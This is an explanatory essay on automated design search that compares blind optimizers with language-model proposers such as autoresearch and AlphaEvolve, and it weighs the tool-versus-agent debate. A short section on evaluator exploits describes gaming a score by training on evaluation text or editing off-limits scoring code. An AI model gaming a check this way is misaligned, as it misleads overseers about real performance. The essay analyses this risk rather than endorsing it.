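# Blind search, language-model proposers and what makes a design tool an agent

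## What is an automated design search, and what is disputed about it?

In an automated design search, a computer looks for a good design by trying many of them. One program proposes a candidate, another scores it, and the scores influence which candidates come next. The method suits problems that *DeltaEvolve* (Jiang, Ding and Zhu, 2026) describes as hard to solve directly but easy to check. For instance, nobody can simply write down the tightest packing of a set of hexagons, but a short program can measure any proposed packing.

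In older tools, the component that proposes candidates has no information about the subject. It generates them at random or varies those that have scored well. In newer tools, a language model proposes the candidates, and it may have a good deal of information about hexagons, the scoring program, and its own place in the search. People disagree about whether such a tool is an agent, whether it could become one, and how much its safety depends on the answer.

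### The loop

A design search has four parts. The *search space* is the set of candidates that the search is able to produce. The *proposer* produces the next candidate from that set. The *evaluator*, which may be a program, a laboratory experiment or a human judge, gives the candidate a score. The *selection rule* decides which past candidates and scores the proposer gets to build on. Together they make a short algorithm:

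```
H ← empty                     (every candidate tried, with its score)
M ← empty                     (what the proposer gets to see)
repeat until the budget runs out:
    x ← propose(search space, M)
    y ← evaluate(x)
    H ← H plus (x, y)
    M ← select(H)
return the best-scoring candidate in H
```

In random search the proposer ignores M, and the scores are used only in the last line. In hill climbing the selection rule keeps the single best candidate so far, and the proposer makes a small change to it. Jiang and colleagues describe the same loop with a language model as the proposer. Their evaluator R assigns a number to every program p, and the aim is to find p* = arg max R(p). The model receives a task description and a context C, and returns a program. Its weights stay fixed during the search, so anything gained from earlier rounds must be in C, which the selection rule rebuilds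 from the history each time.

### A small language model with 14 settings

Andrej Karpathy (2026), a founding employee of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, published a working loop of this kind in *autoresearch*, small enough to follow in detail. The repository has three main files. The first is the training script of a small language model, and the AI system running the search may change anything in it. The second holds the data preparation and evaluation code and is labelled "do not modify". The third contains plain-language instructions written by a human. The system edits the script, trains the model for five minutes, checks whether the score improved, keeps or discards the edit, and repeats, about twelve times an hour. Karpathy calls this system an agent, as most software developers now call a language model with tools. Whether it is an agent in a stricter sense is part of the dispute.

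The score is the validation loss in bits per byte, or val_bpb. The evaluation code takes text that the model did not train on and measures how well the model predicts it:

val_bpb = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here the tᵢ are the tokens (the word fragments the model processes), p is the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next, and B is the length of the text in bytes. A model that assigns higher probability to the unseen text gets a lower score, which is better. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens keeps the comparison fair when a candidate changes the model's vocabulary.

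Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, turned the same script into a fixed search space. Their parser collected every top-level variable with a name in capitals and a literal value. This gave 14 settings, including network depth, two batch sizes and four learning rates. The researchers then chose a range for each by hand. Thirteen are numbers, and the last selects one of six attention patterns, which determine how much of the preceding text each layer can use.

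Thirteen of the fourteen settings are numbers. Dividing the range of each number into just five bands gives 5¹³ combinations, about 1.2 billion, even with the attention pattern fixed. One graphics processor running five-minute trials can test only 288 of them in a day, so the result of the search depends almost entirely on which candidates the proposer picks.

A random sampler needs only the range of values for each setting. On every trial, it draws a value for each setting and hands over the set, regardless of earlier results. If a draw combines a very deep network with a large batch, the run may exhaust the processor's memory and crash, but the sampler is just as likely to draw a similar combination later.

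Ferreira and colleagues give a language model a page of text containing the goal (minimise val_bpb), the kind of network, the dataset, the processor and its memory, a warning about the settings that tend to cause crashes, the permitted ranges, and the results of earlier trials, including crashes. They ask the model to use what it knows about how such networks train and to reply with only a set of values.

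The table compares the two kinds of proposal for four of the settings. The random draw is invented. The last two columns come from a real trial of a hybrid method, in which the language model receives a proposal from CMA-ES and may replace it. CMA-ES is an older technique that samples around the settings that have scored well so far.

| Setting | Range | Starting value | Random draw (invented) | CMA-ES proposal | Language model's replacement |
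|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern (S = short window, L = long) | six patterns | SSSL | LSSL | LLLL | SSSS |
| Batch size on the device | 32–256 | 128 | 201 | 61 | 64 |
| Total batch size | 65,536–2,097,152 | 524,288 | 1,310,466 | 133,143 | 131,072 |
| Learning rate for scalar parameters | 0.05–2.0 | 0.5 | 1.37 | 0.208 | 0.3 |

CMA-ES treats SSSS and LLLL as labels with scores attached. Ferreira and colleagues attribute the language model's changes to knowledge of transformers, the type of network it was tuning: short attention windows save memory, and batch sizes that are powers of two (as 64 and 131,072 are) suit the hardware. Their interpretation is plausible, but the model gave only four new values and didn't state these reasons, because the prompt forbade any explanation.

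Ferreira and colleagues also ran the search as Karpathy designed it. In that version, the model receives the whole training script and returns a complete rewritten one, with a line describing the change. This expands the search space from 14 settings to any training script the model can write.

### Tool, agent, world model, exploit

Discussions of the word *tool* usually start with an essay by Holden Karnofsky (2012), *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing an organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. In his account, tools and agents are both programs that first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the data D. A tool then shows A to a person, along with the likely consequences and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries A out.

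*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an *agent* differently, as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. This second meaning is more useful for design searches because someone could test it by changing what a system's actions lead to, letting the system find out, and seeing whether it acts differently.

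A *world model* is a representation of how things work that can predict the effects of actions, including untried ones. A formula fitted to past trials that predicts val_bpb from 14 settings covers much less. It cannot predict, for example, what happens if someone unplugs the machine.

An *evaluator exploit* is a candidate that scores well because of a flaw in the evaluator, without doing the intended task. For example, a rewritten training script could train the model on the same text that the evaluation code uses. Val_bpb would fall sharply, but the model would be no better at predicting other text. Karpathy's off-limits evaluation file guards against the crudest exploits, which rewrite the scoring code, provided that the system does not edit the file anyway.

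### The dispute

Karnofsky's own example of a tool is Google Maps. The program considers many routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and shows the best one. The user can take it or ask for another. Karnofsky grants that one could fit a utility function to the program's behavior, as to any set of actions, but he denies that any such function drives it. He writes that describing such a program as "wanting" something is a category error. It may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong answer first, but there is no reason to expect it to trick anyone. The same reasoning seems reassuring about design search, because the loop returns high-scoring candidates, a person decides what to do with them, and no part of the arrangement would want anything.

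Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the organisation under assessment, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He disputed that a program that only plans avoids the safety problems of one that acts. In his view, someone still has to look at the mathematics and work out what it would do in the real world, which takes specialised skill. On this view, the danger comes from the power of the search. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the writer Gwern, adds that a capable tool will contain its own planners, which might find dangerous strategies, and that competition will push people to turn their tools into agents anyway. Eric Drexler, by contrast, argued in 2019 that narrow tools would have the economic advantage.

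These positions conflict less than they seem to. Karnofsky's argument is about motive, and the claim about strong search doesn't depend on motive. If the best-scoring candidate is harmful and someone uses it, the harm is the same whether or not the search had a motive. So one could fully accept the argument about the category error and still think a powerful search dangerous, but the danger wouldn't show that the search intended harm.

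A design search also fits the description of a tool less well than Google Maps does. Google Maps can score a route without driving it, but Autoresearch has to run each candidate to score it, so it runs a lot of code before anyone reads a result. In Karpathy's own trial, the system ran 700 experiments in two days, according to Kahn (2026) in *The Karpathy Loop*. Karnofsky foresaw part of this problem. He allows a tool some "pre-determined, safe set of simple actions" for collecting data, with more autonomy once experience shows that it is safe. Training a network with 14 numbers inside fixed ranges arguably qualifies as a safe, simple action, but running whatever script a language model has just written is much harder to count as one.

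### Why the language model reopened the question

When autoresearch became popular in March 2026, some critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the automated tuning of machine-learning systems that researchers at Google, Microsoft and other laboratories had practised for years. The loop is the same, but Kahn argues that the proposer is different, because AutoML systems tend to rely on random variation or evolutionary algorithms and do not read research papers or form hypotheses about what might help. Karpathy made the same point more bluntly. He dismissed older neural architecture search, which automates the design of networks, as useless by comparison with "an *actual* LLM writing arbitrary code" that learns from earlier experiments and has access to the internet.

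That argument was about power, and nobody in it asked whether the system was an agent. (Ferreira and colleagues later tested the claim about power, though with models that had no internet access or other tools.) But the features that Karpathy boasts of also bear on the older dispute. A random sampler receives only the ranges, so it can't use facts about its evaluator. The language model in the running example receives the name of the score, the time limit, the hardware and the ways in which runs fail. It also has whatever it learned in training about how people measure language models and how those measurements go wrong. It could in principle choose a candidate because of how the candidate will affect the score, which comes close to the definition of an agent.

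Laboratories are also using these proposers for broader tasks than tuning. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe a system built at Anthropic in which language-model agents propose ideas, run experiments and iterate on the open research problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

### The searcher and the thing it finds

So far the question has been whether the searcher is an agent. The same question applies to what the search returns, and the two answers can differ. A language model that understands its evaluator well may be tuning 14 numbers, and a list of 14 numbers isn't an agent under anyone's definition. Jiang and colleagues point out that when the candidates are programs, a candidate may itself contain a search or optimisation procedure. So a proposer that knows nothing could, in principle, find a program that plans.

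Kenton and colleagues show how easily a system can be confused with the process that created it. A thermostat will not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, so the thermostat alone is not an agent by their test. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does pass. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, they likewise count the training process as an agent but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

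The running example behaves in the same way. Changing the evaluator to reward small models makes even a loop with a random proposer return different settings, because the last line of the algorithm picks a different winner. The loop as a whole has adapted, but the sampler inside it draws exactly as before, and the returned settings will never adapt to anything. Someone who calls a design search an agent, or denies that it is one, could mean the loop, the sampler or the settings, and evidence about one is often no evidence about the others.

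## What is a blind searcher blind to?

The random sampler in the running example ignores even its own results. Most older design tools do respond to results, some in elaborate ways, and people still call them blind. These tools all base their proposals only on the search space and the past scores, and use no information about what the candidates are or how the scores arise.

Suppose someone replaces the names of the 14 settings with x₁ to x₁₄ and keeps the ranges. Random search, an evolutionary algorithm, CMA-ES and Bayesian optimization would propose exactly the same values as before if started from the same random seed. A language model would have much less information to use, because its prompt would no longer mention depth, batch sizes or learning rates.

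### Random search

Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, describe random search as a series of independent draws from a uniform distribution over the search space. Because no draw depends on another, an experimenter can add trials, ignore the ones that crashed, or run them all at once on different machines. Independence also makes the odds easy to calculate. If the candidates worth finding fill a volume v of a space with total volume V, one draw misses them with probability 1 − v/V, and T draws all miss with that probability raised to the power T. So the chance of at least one hit is

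P(hit) = 1 − (1 − v/V)ᵀ

Sixty trials have a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ chance, or about 95%, of reaching the best 5% of the space. At five minutes each, they take five hours. A full day allows 288 trials, which have about a 94% chance of reaching the best 1%.

The number of settings doesn't appear in the formula, which makes random search look better than it is. A candidate in the best 5% may still score much worse than the optimum. The good region can also be tiny. If a good result required all 14 settings to lie in the correct half of their ranges, that region would fill 1/16,384 of the space, and 60 trials would have less than a 0.4% chance of reaching it. If only three settings mattered, the region would fill an eighth of the space, and 60 trials would almost certainly reach it.

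Real tuning problems often resemble the easier case. Bergstra and Bengio tuned small neural networks with seven settings on eight sets of images, and found that one to four of the settings mattered much for any one set. The learning rate always mattered, but which others mattered varied from set to set. This explains why random search usually beats a grid, which tries every combination of a few chosen values. With two settings and nine trials, a 3 × 3 grid tests only three values of each setting, while nine random draws test nine values of each. If one setting is irrelevant, the random search has still tried nine values of the other.

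### Evolution and CMA-ES

An evolutionary algorithm adds memory. A simple version for the running example might start with 20 random candidates, train and score each one, and keep the best five. It then makes 20 new candidates by copying those five and changing their numbers by small random amounts, and repeats the process. Many versions also combine the settings of two parents. A day's budget would be enough for 14 such generations.

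The mutation step has no information about which changes will help. It raises a learning rate as often as it lowers it, regardless of which would be better. The search improves because selection chooses which candidates to mutate. If similar candidates tend to have similar scores, a small random change to a good candidate is more likely to produce another good one than drawing a new candidate at random. If they don't, mutating the survivors works no better than mutating any other candidates.

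CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) replaces the list of survivors with a probability distribution. Ferreira and colleagues describe its internal state as a mean vector, a step size and a covariance matrix. Each new candidate is

x = m + σz, where z ~ N(0, C)

The mean m is a complete set of values, the algorithm's current best estimate of where the good candidates lie. The step size σ sets how far from m it samples. The covariance matrix C sets the shape of the cloud of samples, including which settings tend to rise and fall together. One round works as follows:

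1. Draw a batch of candidates from the distribution, evaluate them and rank them by score.
2. Move m to a weighted average of the better candidates, with the most weight on the best.
3. Stretch C along the directions in which the successful candidates lay.
4. Increase σ if the recent moves of m have pointed the same way, and reduce it if they have tended to cancel out.

The matrix C can come to reflect subtle facts about the design space. For example, a deep network and a large batch may together use enough memory to crash the run. Ferreira and colleagues recorded every such crash as a val_bpb of 100, when working candidates score around 1. Candidates that crash this way therefore rank last, and C can acquire a negative entry for depth and batch size, so that deeper networks tend to be sampled with smaller batches. In their experiments, 16% of the CMA-ES trials ran out of memory, compared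 with 56% for random search.

The failed trials leave CMA-ES with a distribution that has less probability in some places, but no record of the memory limit that made them fail. Standard CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the scores, so a crash could have scored 1,000 instead of 100 without changing anything. If someone doubled the processor's memory halfway through the run, the algorithm would keep avoiding large batches until new scores reshaped the distribution.

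### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization predicts scores for untried candidates, which random search and CMA-ES never do. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) breaks it into a probabilistic score model fitted to past trials, an acquisition function that uses the model to rate untried candidates, and a rule that selects the highest-rated one. The search evaluates that candidate, refits the model and repeats.

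The usual score model is a Gaussian process, which predicts the score of a new candidate from the scores of similar ones. In the version that Bergstra and Bengio used to analyse their results, the similarity between two values a and b of one setting is

k(a, b) = exp(−((a − b)/l)²)

and the similarity between two candidates is the product over all the settings. The length scale l determines how quickly similarity falls off. Take network depth, which runs from 4 to 24. Depths of 8 and 12 lie 0.2 apart once the range has been rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With a length scale of 1 their similarity is 0.96, so a result at one depth is good evidence about the other. With a length scale of 0.2 it is only 0.37. Fitting the model means finding the length scales that best explain the scores so far, and a short length scale marks a setting to which the score is sensitive.

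For any candidate, the model then gives a predicted score μ and a standard deviation σ (here a measure of uncertainty, not a step size). Uncertainty is low near past trials and rises with distance from them. A common acquisition function is *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best score so far, counting any failure to beat it as zero. When lower scores are better and the best so far is y*, it is

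EI = σ × (φ(z) + zΦ(z)), where z = (y* − μ)/σ

with φ and Φ the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the best val_bpb so far is 0.978 and the choice lies between two candidates:

| Candidate | Predicted score | z | Chance of beating 0.978 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.980 ± 0.002 | −1 | 16% | 0.002 × (0.2420 − 0.1587) ≈ 0.00017 |
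| B | 0.979 ± 0.0005 | −2 | 2% | 0.0005 × (0.0540 − 0.0455) ≈ 0.000004 |

The model predicts that both will fall short, A by more. But A's prediction is so much less certain that its expected improvement is about forty times larger, so the search tests A. An engineer might justify choosing A by saying that nobody has properly explored that part of the space. The program chooses A by arithmetic on five numbers, none of which has anything to do with graphics processors or language.

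Bergstra's *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* based two sequential tuning methods on the same criterion. The score model need not be a Gaussian process. Ferreira and colleagues also tested SMAC, which predicts scores with a random forest (a large set of decision trees), and TPE, the tree-structured Parzen estimator. TPE estimates where good and bad trials tend to lie and proposes candidates that look more like the good ones.

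Bayesian optimization thus contains a second search. In his essay *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski observes that when each evaluation takes a lot of resources, it can help to plan test points for the information they will give, and that a search may model its score landscape and search that model to choose its next point. The inner search can rate thousands of candidates in the time it takes to train one network, but its rules don't change with experience. Brunzema and colleagues describe standard Bayesian optimization as a *fixed policy*. The Ax software, for instance, begins with evenly spread points and later switches to its score model, but its designers set the rule for switching before the first trial.

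### Is a score model a world model?

One could object to calling this blind, because a Gaussian process is a model that predicts the results of untried candidates, much as a world model would.

The objection is right that a score model makes predictions as a world model does, though only of one number and only within the 14 settings. But it represents the score as a function of the parameters and does not represent the process that turns those parameters into a score. Suppose Karpathy's time limit changed from five minutes to ten. A larger network could now train on enough text to overtake a smaller one. An engineer could work this out in advance, because the engineer's model includes the number of training steps that fit into the time. The Gaussian process has no variable for time, so it would make the same predictions with the same confidence, and they would be wrong until enough ten-minute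 trials had replaced the old ones.

The same limitation applies to explanation. Bergstra and Bengio used a Gaussian process to find that the learning rate was important on every set of images. That is useful, but identical numbers from a chemical plant, with the temperature of a tank in place of the learning rate, would have produced the same result.

A score model can include knowledge of the process. For example, an engineer could write a formula for memory use in terms of depth, width and batch size, and have the model use it to predict crashes. Brunzema and colleagues note that such tailored models can speed up a search, but that they are hard to derive, capture only a fraction of what experts know, and are rarely built. They use "black-box" optimization to mean optimization without gradients (formulas for how the score changes with each setting), which doesn't imply complete ignorance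 of the problem. How blind a search is therefore depends on what someone has built into it, not on the algorithm's name.

A change in the hardware separates the grades:

| Grade | Example | What past trials leave behind | If the processor's memory doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Random search | Nothing | It draws as before |
| Memory of scores | Evolution, CMA-ES | Survivors, or a distribution built from them | It avoids large batches until new scores favour them |
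| Score model | Bayesian optimization | A predicted score and an uncertainty for every candidate | It predicts crashes that would no longer happen, until new trials correct it |
| Model of the process | An engineer, or a score model with a memory formula | Estimates of the quantities behind the score | It can change its predictions before the next trial, given news of the change |

The lines between these categories are not sharp. Demski counts algorithms that estimate the distribution of good candidates as modelling the score landscape, and CMA-ES is close to that family, even though it never outputs a predicted score. The distinction between modelling the score and modelling the process matters more, because only a model of the process can represent the evaluator as something with parts.

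### What "blind" has meant

The psychologist Donald Campbell brought the word "blind" into the study of thinking in 1960. He argued that creative thought, like other ways of gaining knowledge, works by *blind variation and selective retention*, in which the mind produces trial ideas without knowing which will succeed and keeps those that do. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, points out that Campbell didn't cite Darwin. Campbell drew on earlier writers such as Alexander Bain, whose 1855 book preceded *On the Origin of Species*. Campbell never defined "blind" exactly, and years later he tried to replace it with "unjustified".

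The philosopher Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, found three different ideas under the one word:

- Variation is *random* if every variant is equally likely.
- It is *undirected* if the usefulness of a variant has no influence on its chance of appearing. Biologists mean this when they call mutation blind.
- It is *unjustified* if whoever produces a variant doesn't know in advance whether it will be worthwhile.

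Variation can be biased without being directed. Kronfeldner, following the philosopher Elliott Sober, counts a change from A to B as directed if it is more probable than the reverse change because B is fitter. A mutation rule that doubled the batch size more often than it halved it would be biased, but it would be undirected if it did so regardless of the scores.

Uniform random search is blind in all three senses. Simple mutation is undirected but not random, because small changes are more likely than large ones. CMA-ES and Bayesian optimization arguably fail the biologist's test, because they propose more candidates from a region when candidates there have scored well. Their proposals are still unjustified, because each needs a trial to show whether it works. A strict reader of Kronfeldner would therefore not call Bayesian optimization blind. Computer scientists who do call it blind mean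 only that it lacks information about the candidates and the source of the scores.

Simonton prefers a scale. He gives every idea three numbers between 0 and 1: p, the initial probability that the person produces it; u, its final usefulness; and v, how much the person knew beforehand about that usefulness. The *sightedness* of the idea is

s = p × u × v

and the idea is blind to the extent that v is close to 0. His example of an intermediate case is James Watson working out with molecular models how the four bases of DNA fit together. Watson knew that one of four combinations had to work, so v was about 0.25 for each. The quadratic formula gives a sightedness of 1, since a mathematician goes straight to it and knows that the answer will be correct.

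Simonton designed the measure for human ideas, but it applies fairly well to search programs. A uniform sampler has v = 0, so even a very useful draw has a sightedness of zero. In Bayesian optimization the selection rule always picks the top-rated candidate, so p = 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the candidate's usefulness is 0.8 and the score model's v is 0.5. The sightedness is then 0.4. On Simonton's scale, a Gaussian process can therefore raise a search well above blindness without any information about transformers.

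The scale is limited here because the parameter v measures knowledge of how useful a candidate will be, which a person can have without understanding why. A well-fitted Gaussian process and an experienced engineer might predict the same candidate's score with equal accuracy. They would then have the same v, and the difference between them would show only when the hardware, the time limit or the evaluator changed.

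Simonton equated blind variation with random variation in earlier work, but he now considers that unwarranted, and his scale separates the two. A systematic scan, such as a grid search, is not random, but it is as blind as a random search if nobody knows where on the scan the answer lies.

### The critics

Critics of Campbell object that useful variation is never wholly blind. Kronfeldner develops their argument with August Kekulé's discovery that the benzene molecule forms a ring. Kekulé's knowledge of chemistry influenced which structures occurred to him, and he used the same knowledge to judge them. The factors that produced the idea overlapped with those that selected it, so the variation was guided. She thinks laboratory studies of problem-solving support this, since prior knowledge makes good guesses more likely. She also rejects talk of "degrees of blindness", because blindness in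 the biologist's sense is the complete absence of guidance, so only guidance can come in degrees.

Gabora (2013) objects to the other half of the theory. When an artist makes a series of sketches, each one changes how the artist judges the next, so the sketches don't compete under a common test. This may be a serious problem for a theory of how Picasso painted *Guernica*, but it matters little for the usual kind of design search, where the same evaluation code scores every candidate.

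Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suggested that the dispute had lasted half a century because neither side had defined its terms. Kronfeldner largely agrees that the dispute is about interpretation rather than facts. Both sides accept that prior knowledge shapes the search for ideas but doesn't determine the result.

Campbell answered the critics in his discussion of the Logic Theorist, an early program by Herbert Simon and others that proved theorems in logic. The blog post *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020) quotes from it. The program kept any transformation that made a formula more similar to the one it was trying to prove, and discarded the rest. Campbell accepted that this rule greatly reduced the search. He called such selectivity "already achieved wisdom", a partial truth that somebody had found earlier, and held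 that the search within the reduced space was still blind. The rule also excluded every proof that had to move away from the target before approaching it. The web page *The Principle of Blind Variation* extends the argument to knowledge in general, arguing that people seldom try things at random, but that the expectations that guide them came from earlier trial and error.

That extension is hard to test, because one can always suppose that some earlier blind search produced the guidance. The narrower claim about the Logic Theorist is more useful. Campbell concedes to the critics that knowledge guides the program, and locates that knowledge in the rule its programmers supplied to narrow the search space.

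### What the no-free-lunch theorem says

Some such knowledge has to come from somewhere, for a mathematical reason. David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorems of 1997 imply, in the summary that Simonton quotes, that all optimization algorithms do equally well on average over all possible problems. The average weights every possible assignment of scores to candidates equally, and the comparison assumes that no algorithm tests the same candidate twice.

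Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and each scores either 0 or 1. There are eight possible problems, one for each combination of scores. If a search tries A and gets a 1, four problems remain possible. B scores 1 in two of them, and so does C. The same is true of the four problems that remain if A scores 0. When all eight problems are counted equally, A's score gives no information about B or C, so no rule can use it to choose better between them. The same counting works for any finite number of candidates and scores.

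The theorem covers all possible problems, and almost all of them are pure noise, in which changing a learning rate from 0.500 to 0.501 could alter the score as much as any other change. In training a network, candidates that are close together usually get similar scores, and an algorithm that uses this similarity will beat one that doesn't. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that random search is as good as CMA-ES at tuning a language model.

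The theorem also doesn't imply that a successful search needs a model of the process. Evolution, CMA-ES and Gaussian processes all get their advantage from some version of a very crude assumption, that similar candidates score alike. The theorem applies to language models too. Averaged over all possible assignments of scores, a language model's knowledge of transformers would be worthless. That knowledge can help only on problems that resemble what the model has learned about.

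### The designer's knowledge

Most of the knowledge in a blind search comes from whoever defines the search space, before the first trial. In the running example, a parser extracted the 14 settings, but they probably still reflect Karpathy's judgment. The parser could find only what he had written as a named constant, and he had presumably named the things he thought worth changing. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that they also needed some domain knowledge to choose their ranges.

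The researchers also chose a logarithmic scale for the scalar parameters' learning rate, which runs from 0.05 to 2.0. On this scale, going from 0.05 to 0.1 counts as the same distance as going from 1.0 to 2.0. Half of all random draws therefore fall below about 0.32, compared with about 14% on a linear scale. Knowing that learning rates act roughly by ratio thus led to a choice that moved more than a third of the draws below 0.32. The figure of 60 trials for the best 5% also depends on such choices, because the 5% is measured on whichever scale the designer picked.

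Widening the search space can make a search take longer but lead to better results. In Bergstra and Bengio's first experiment, eight random trials were enough to match or beat a grid search that averaged 100 trials. They then added several ways of preprocessing the images. Many of these did harm, and random search now needed 32 trials to beat the grid consistently. With 64 or more trials, it found better networks than it had in the narrower space. A designer who leaves out an option keeps the search from wasting trials on it, but also rules out any good designs it might have led to.

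Scoring also involves deciding which results count as objectives and which as constraints. Brunzema and colleagues observe that this is a modelling choice, not a fact about the experiment. Ferreira and colleagues could have treated running out of memory as a separate constraint. Instead, they gave it a score of 100, which expressed a fact about hardware as a score, the only kind of information that every method in their comparison could use.

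A blind searcher does not revise any of this knowledge, which comes from the designer. If the best learning rate for scalar parameters were 3.0, a method confined to the range from 0.05 to 2.0 could not propose it. The best trials would cluster near the upper limit. A person who saw the results would probably widen the range, but standard Bayesian optimization would keep testing values within it until the budget ran out.

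## What does a language model know when it proposes designs?

A blind search can use only the knowledge that its designer built into it. A language model has processed a great deal of code, along with papers, manuals and arguments about code, before a search begins. It can draw on that material in its first proposal, when there are no scores to learn from. Here, a model *knows* something if it has information that can change what it proposes. This definition leaves open whether the model understands that information.

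### From random edits to informed ones

Genetic programming applies the random mutation and selection of an evolutionary algorithm to computer programs instead of settings. Programs suit this method badly because changing one symbol often completely changes what a program does, whereas changing a learning rate by 1% usually changes the score a little. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) replaced the random mutation with a language model.

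The evolutionary loop mutates programs with a *diff model*, a language model trained on many edits that programmers saved to shared code bases. Each edit (a *diff*) came with a commit message describing its purpose, and the model learned to predict the edit from the old file and the message. To mutate a program, the loop gives the model the program and one of three messages, chosen at random. One of them asks for a "small change" to a named function. The rest of the algorithm can stay the same.

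The researchers first tested a short program that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They introduced up to five bugs, four of them misnamed variables and the fifth a wrong divisor, and each method had to repair the program in a single mutation. Conventional mutation's success rate fell exponentially as the number of bugs increased, and none of 100,000 attempts fixed all five. The diff model, which was small even for 2022, could fix all five at once. Random mutation has to find the correction for each misnamed variable separately, whereas a programmer would treat all four as one mistake.

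That test was easy, because such slips are presumably common in the training data and the right answer already existed. In the harder main experiment, the model had to write programs that build walking robots in Sodarace, a simulated world it had not seen in training. Starting from one mediocre hand-written example, the loop produced hundreds of thousands of working robots.

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) then looked for things that nobody had found. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, they presented FunSearch and applied it to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points, each a list of n entries from {0, 1, 2}, with no three in a line. A fixed program builds the set by repeatedly adding the permitted point with the highest priority. The language model writes only the function that assigns the priorities.

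FunSearch's prompt contains two earlier versions of the function, named `priority_v0` and `priority_v1` in order of score, followed by the header of `priority_v2`, with no body. The natural continuation is an improved third version. After about a million completions, FunSearch had found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before, though only four of 140 runs reached it.

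Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the language model in FunSearch "does not use much context about the problem" and serves mainly as a source of varied, valid programs with an occasional interesting idea. Their results also depended little on which model they used. If they are right, FunSearch is close to ordinary evolutionary search, with a mutation step that can write code.

### One step of AlphaEvolve

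*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. The system evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, puts much more context in the prompt, and needs thousands of samples where FunSearch used millions. FunSearch gained nothing from larger models, but AlphaEvolve does better as its models improve, which suggests that it makes more use of their knowledge.

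Novikov and colleagues illustrate one step with a program that trains an image classifier:

1. A person marks the parts of the program that may change and supplies a function that returns its scores.
2. A controller, which is ordinary software, picks a parent program from a database, along with some other programs as inspiration.
3. The controller assembles the prompt. It contains a role ("expert software developer"), an earlier program with its scores, the parent with its scores, rules for writing an edit, and a request for a new idea based on expert knowledge of machine learning.
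4. The model returns a paragraph of reasons and two edits. One increases the number of processing blocks in the network from three to six. The other replaces the Adam optimizer with AdamW, a variant that handles weight decay (a penalty on large weights) differently.
5. The controller finds the exact lines that the model quoted, swaps in the new ones, runs the scoring function and stores the child with its results.

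The controller calls the model only in step 4. The model runs nothing, and it receives its edit's score only if the controller includes that score in a later prompt. Even then, no memory carries over from the call that proposed the edit.

Many such steps can add up to a substantial change. In its best-known result, AlphaEvolve started from a standard optimization program and changed it over 15 mutations. The resulting program found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best general method, which dates from 1969.

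ShinkaEvolve (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) is an open-source system of the same type that adjusts its choice among several language models as the search proceeds. Its published run on a circle-packing problem took 150 generations and cost about $12, according to *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026).

Karpathy's autoresearch dropped the population of programs and gave the model tools. The site vibecodehq lists the steps in autoresearch's instruction file: before its first edit, the system reads the project's files, starts a log of results and runs the unmodified script for comparison. The language model runs the trials and collects the scores itself, whereas in AlphaEvolve the controller does both. The model works within limits, such as a ban on installing new packages (techntrek, 2026).

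### Four kinds of knowledge

A proposer can know about the domain, the evaluator, its own situation, and the people and institutions around it. Each kind of knowledge can come from pretraining (the model's original training on text and code), the prompt, feedback from earlier trials, or tools. The table gives one example for each combination of kind and source. A few of the examples describe what a model could learn, but nobody has shown that a model did learn it.

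| Knowledge of | Pretraining | Prompt | Feedback | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The domain | AdamW usually suits weight decay better than Adam | Hints about how circles pack | High-scoring programs | Running a variant to see what happens |
| The evaluator | Usual ways of scoring image classifiers | A request for near-whole numbers | Several scores whose relation reveals a formula | Reading the scoring code |
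| Its own situation | Published descriptions of systems like AlphaEvolve | An instruction to improve a program iteratively | Logs of runs that hit the time limit | The instruction file and the log of results |
| People and institutions | What a programmer means by a "small change" | The best result that anyone has published | A reviewer's grades for simplicity | A web search for who holds the record |

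A person often supplies the domain knowledge through the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for packing 26 circles into a square advises placing some circles at the corners, varying their sizes and using a particular software library. Gideoni and colleagues ran the system three times with this prompt and three times with one that had almost no advice. The system reached the published result in all three runs with the hints and in one of the three without. With only six runs, the difference could be due to chance. If the hints had no effect, four successes would still be split this way between the two prompts one time in five. But the experiment suggests that some of a system's apparent skill may come from whoever wrote its prompt.

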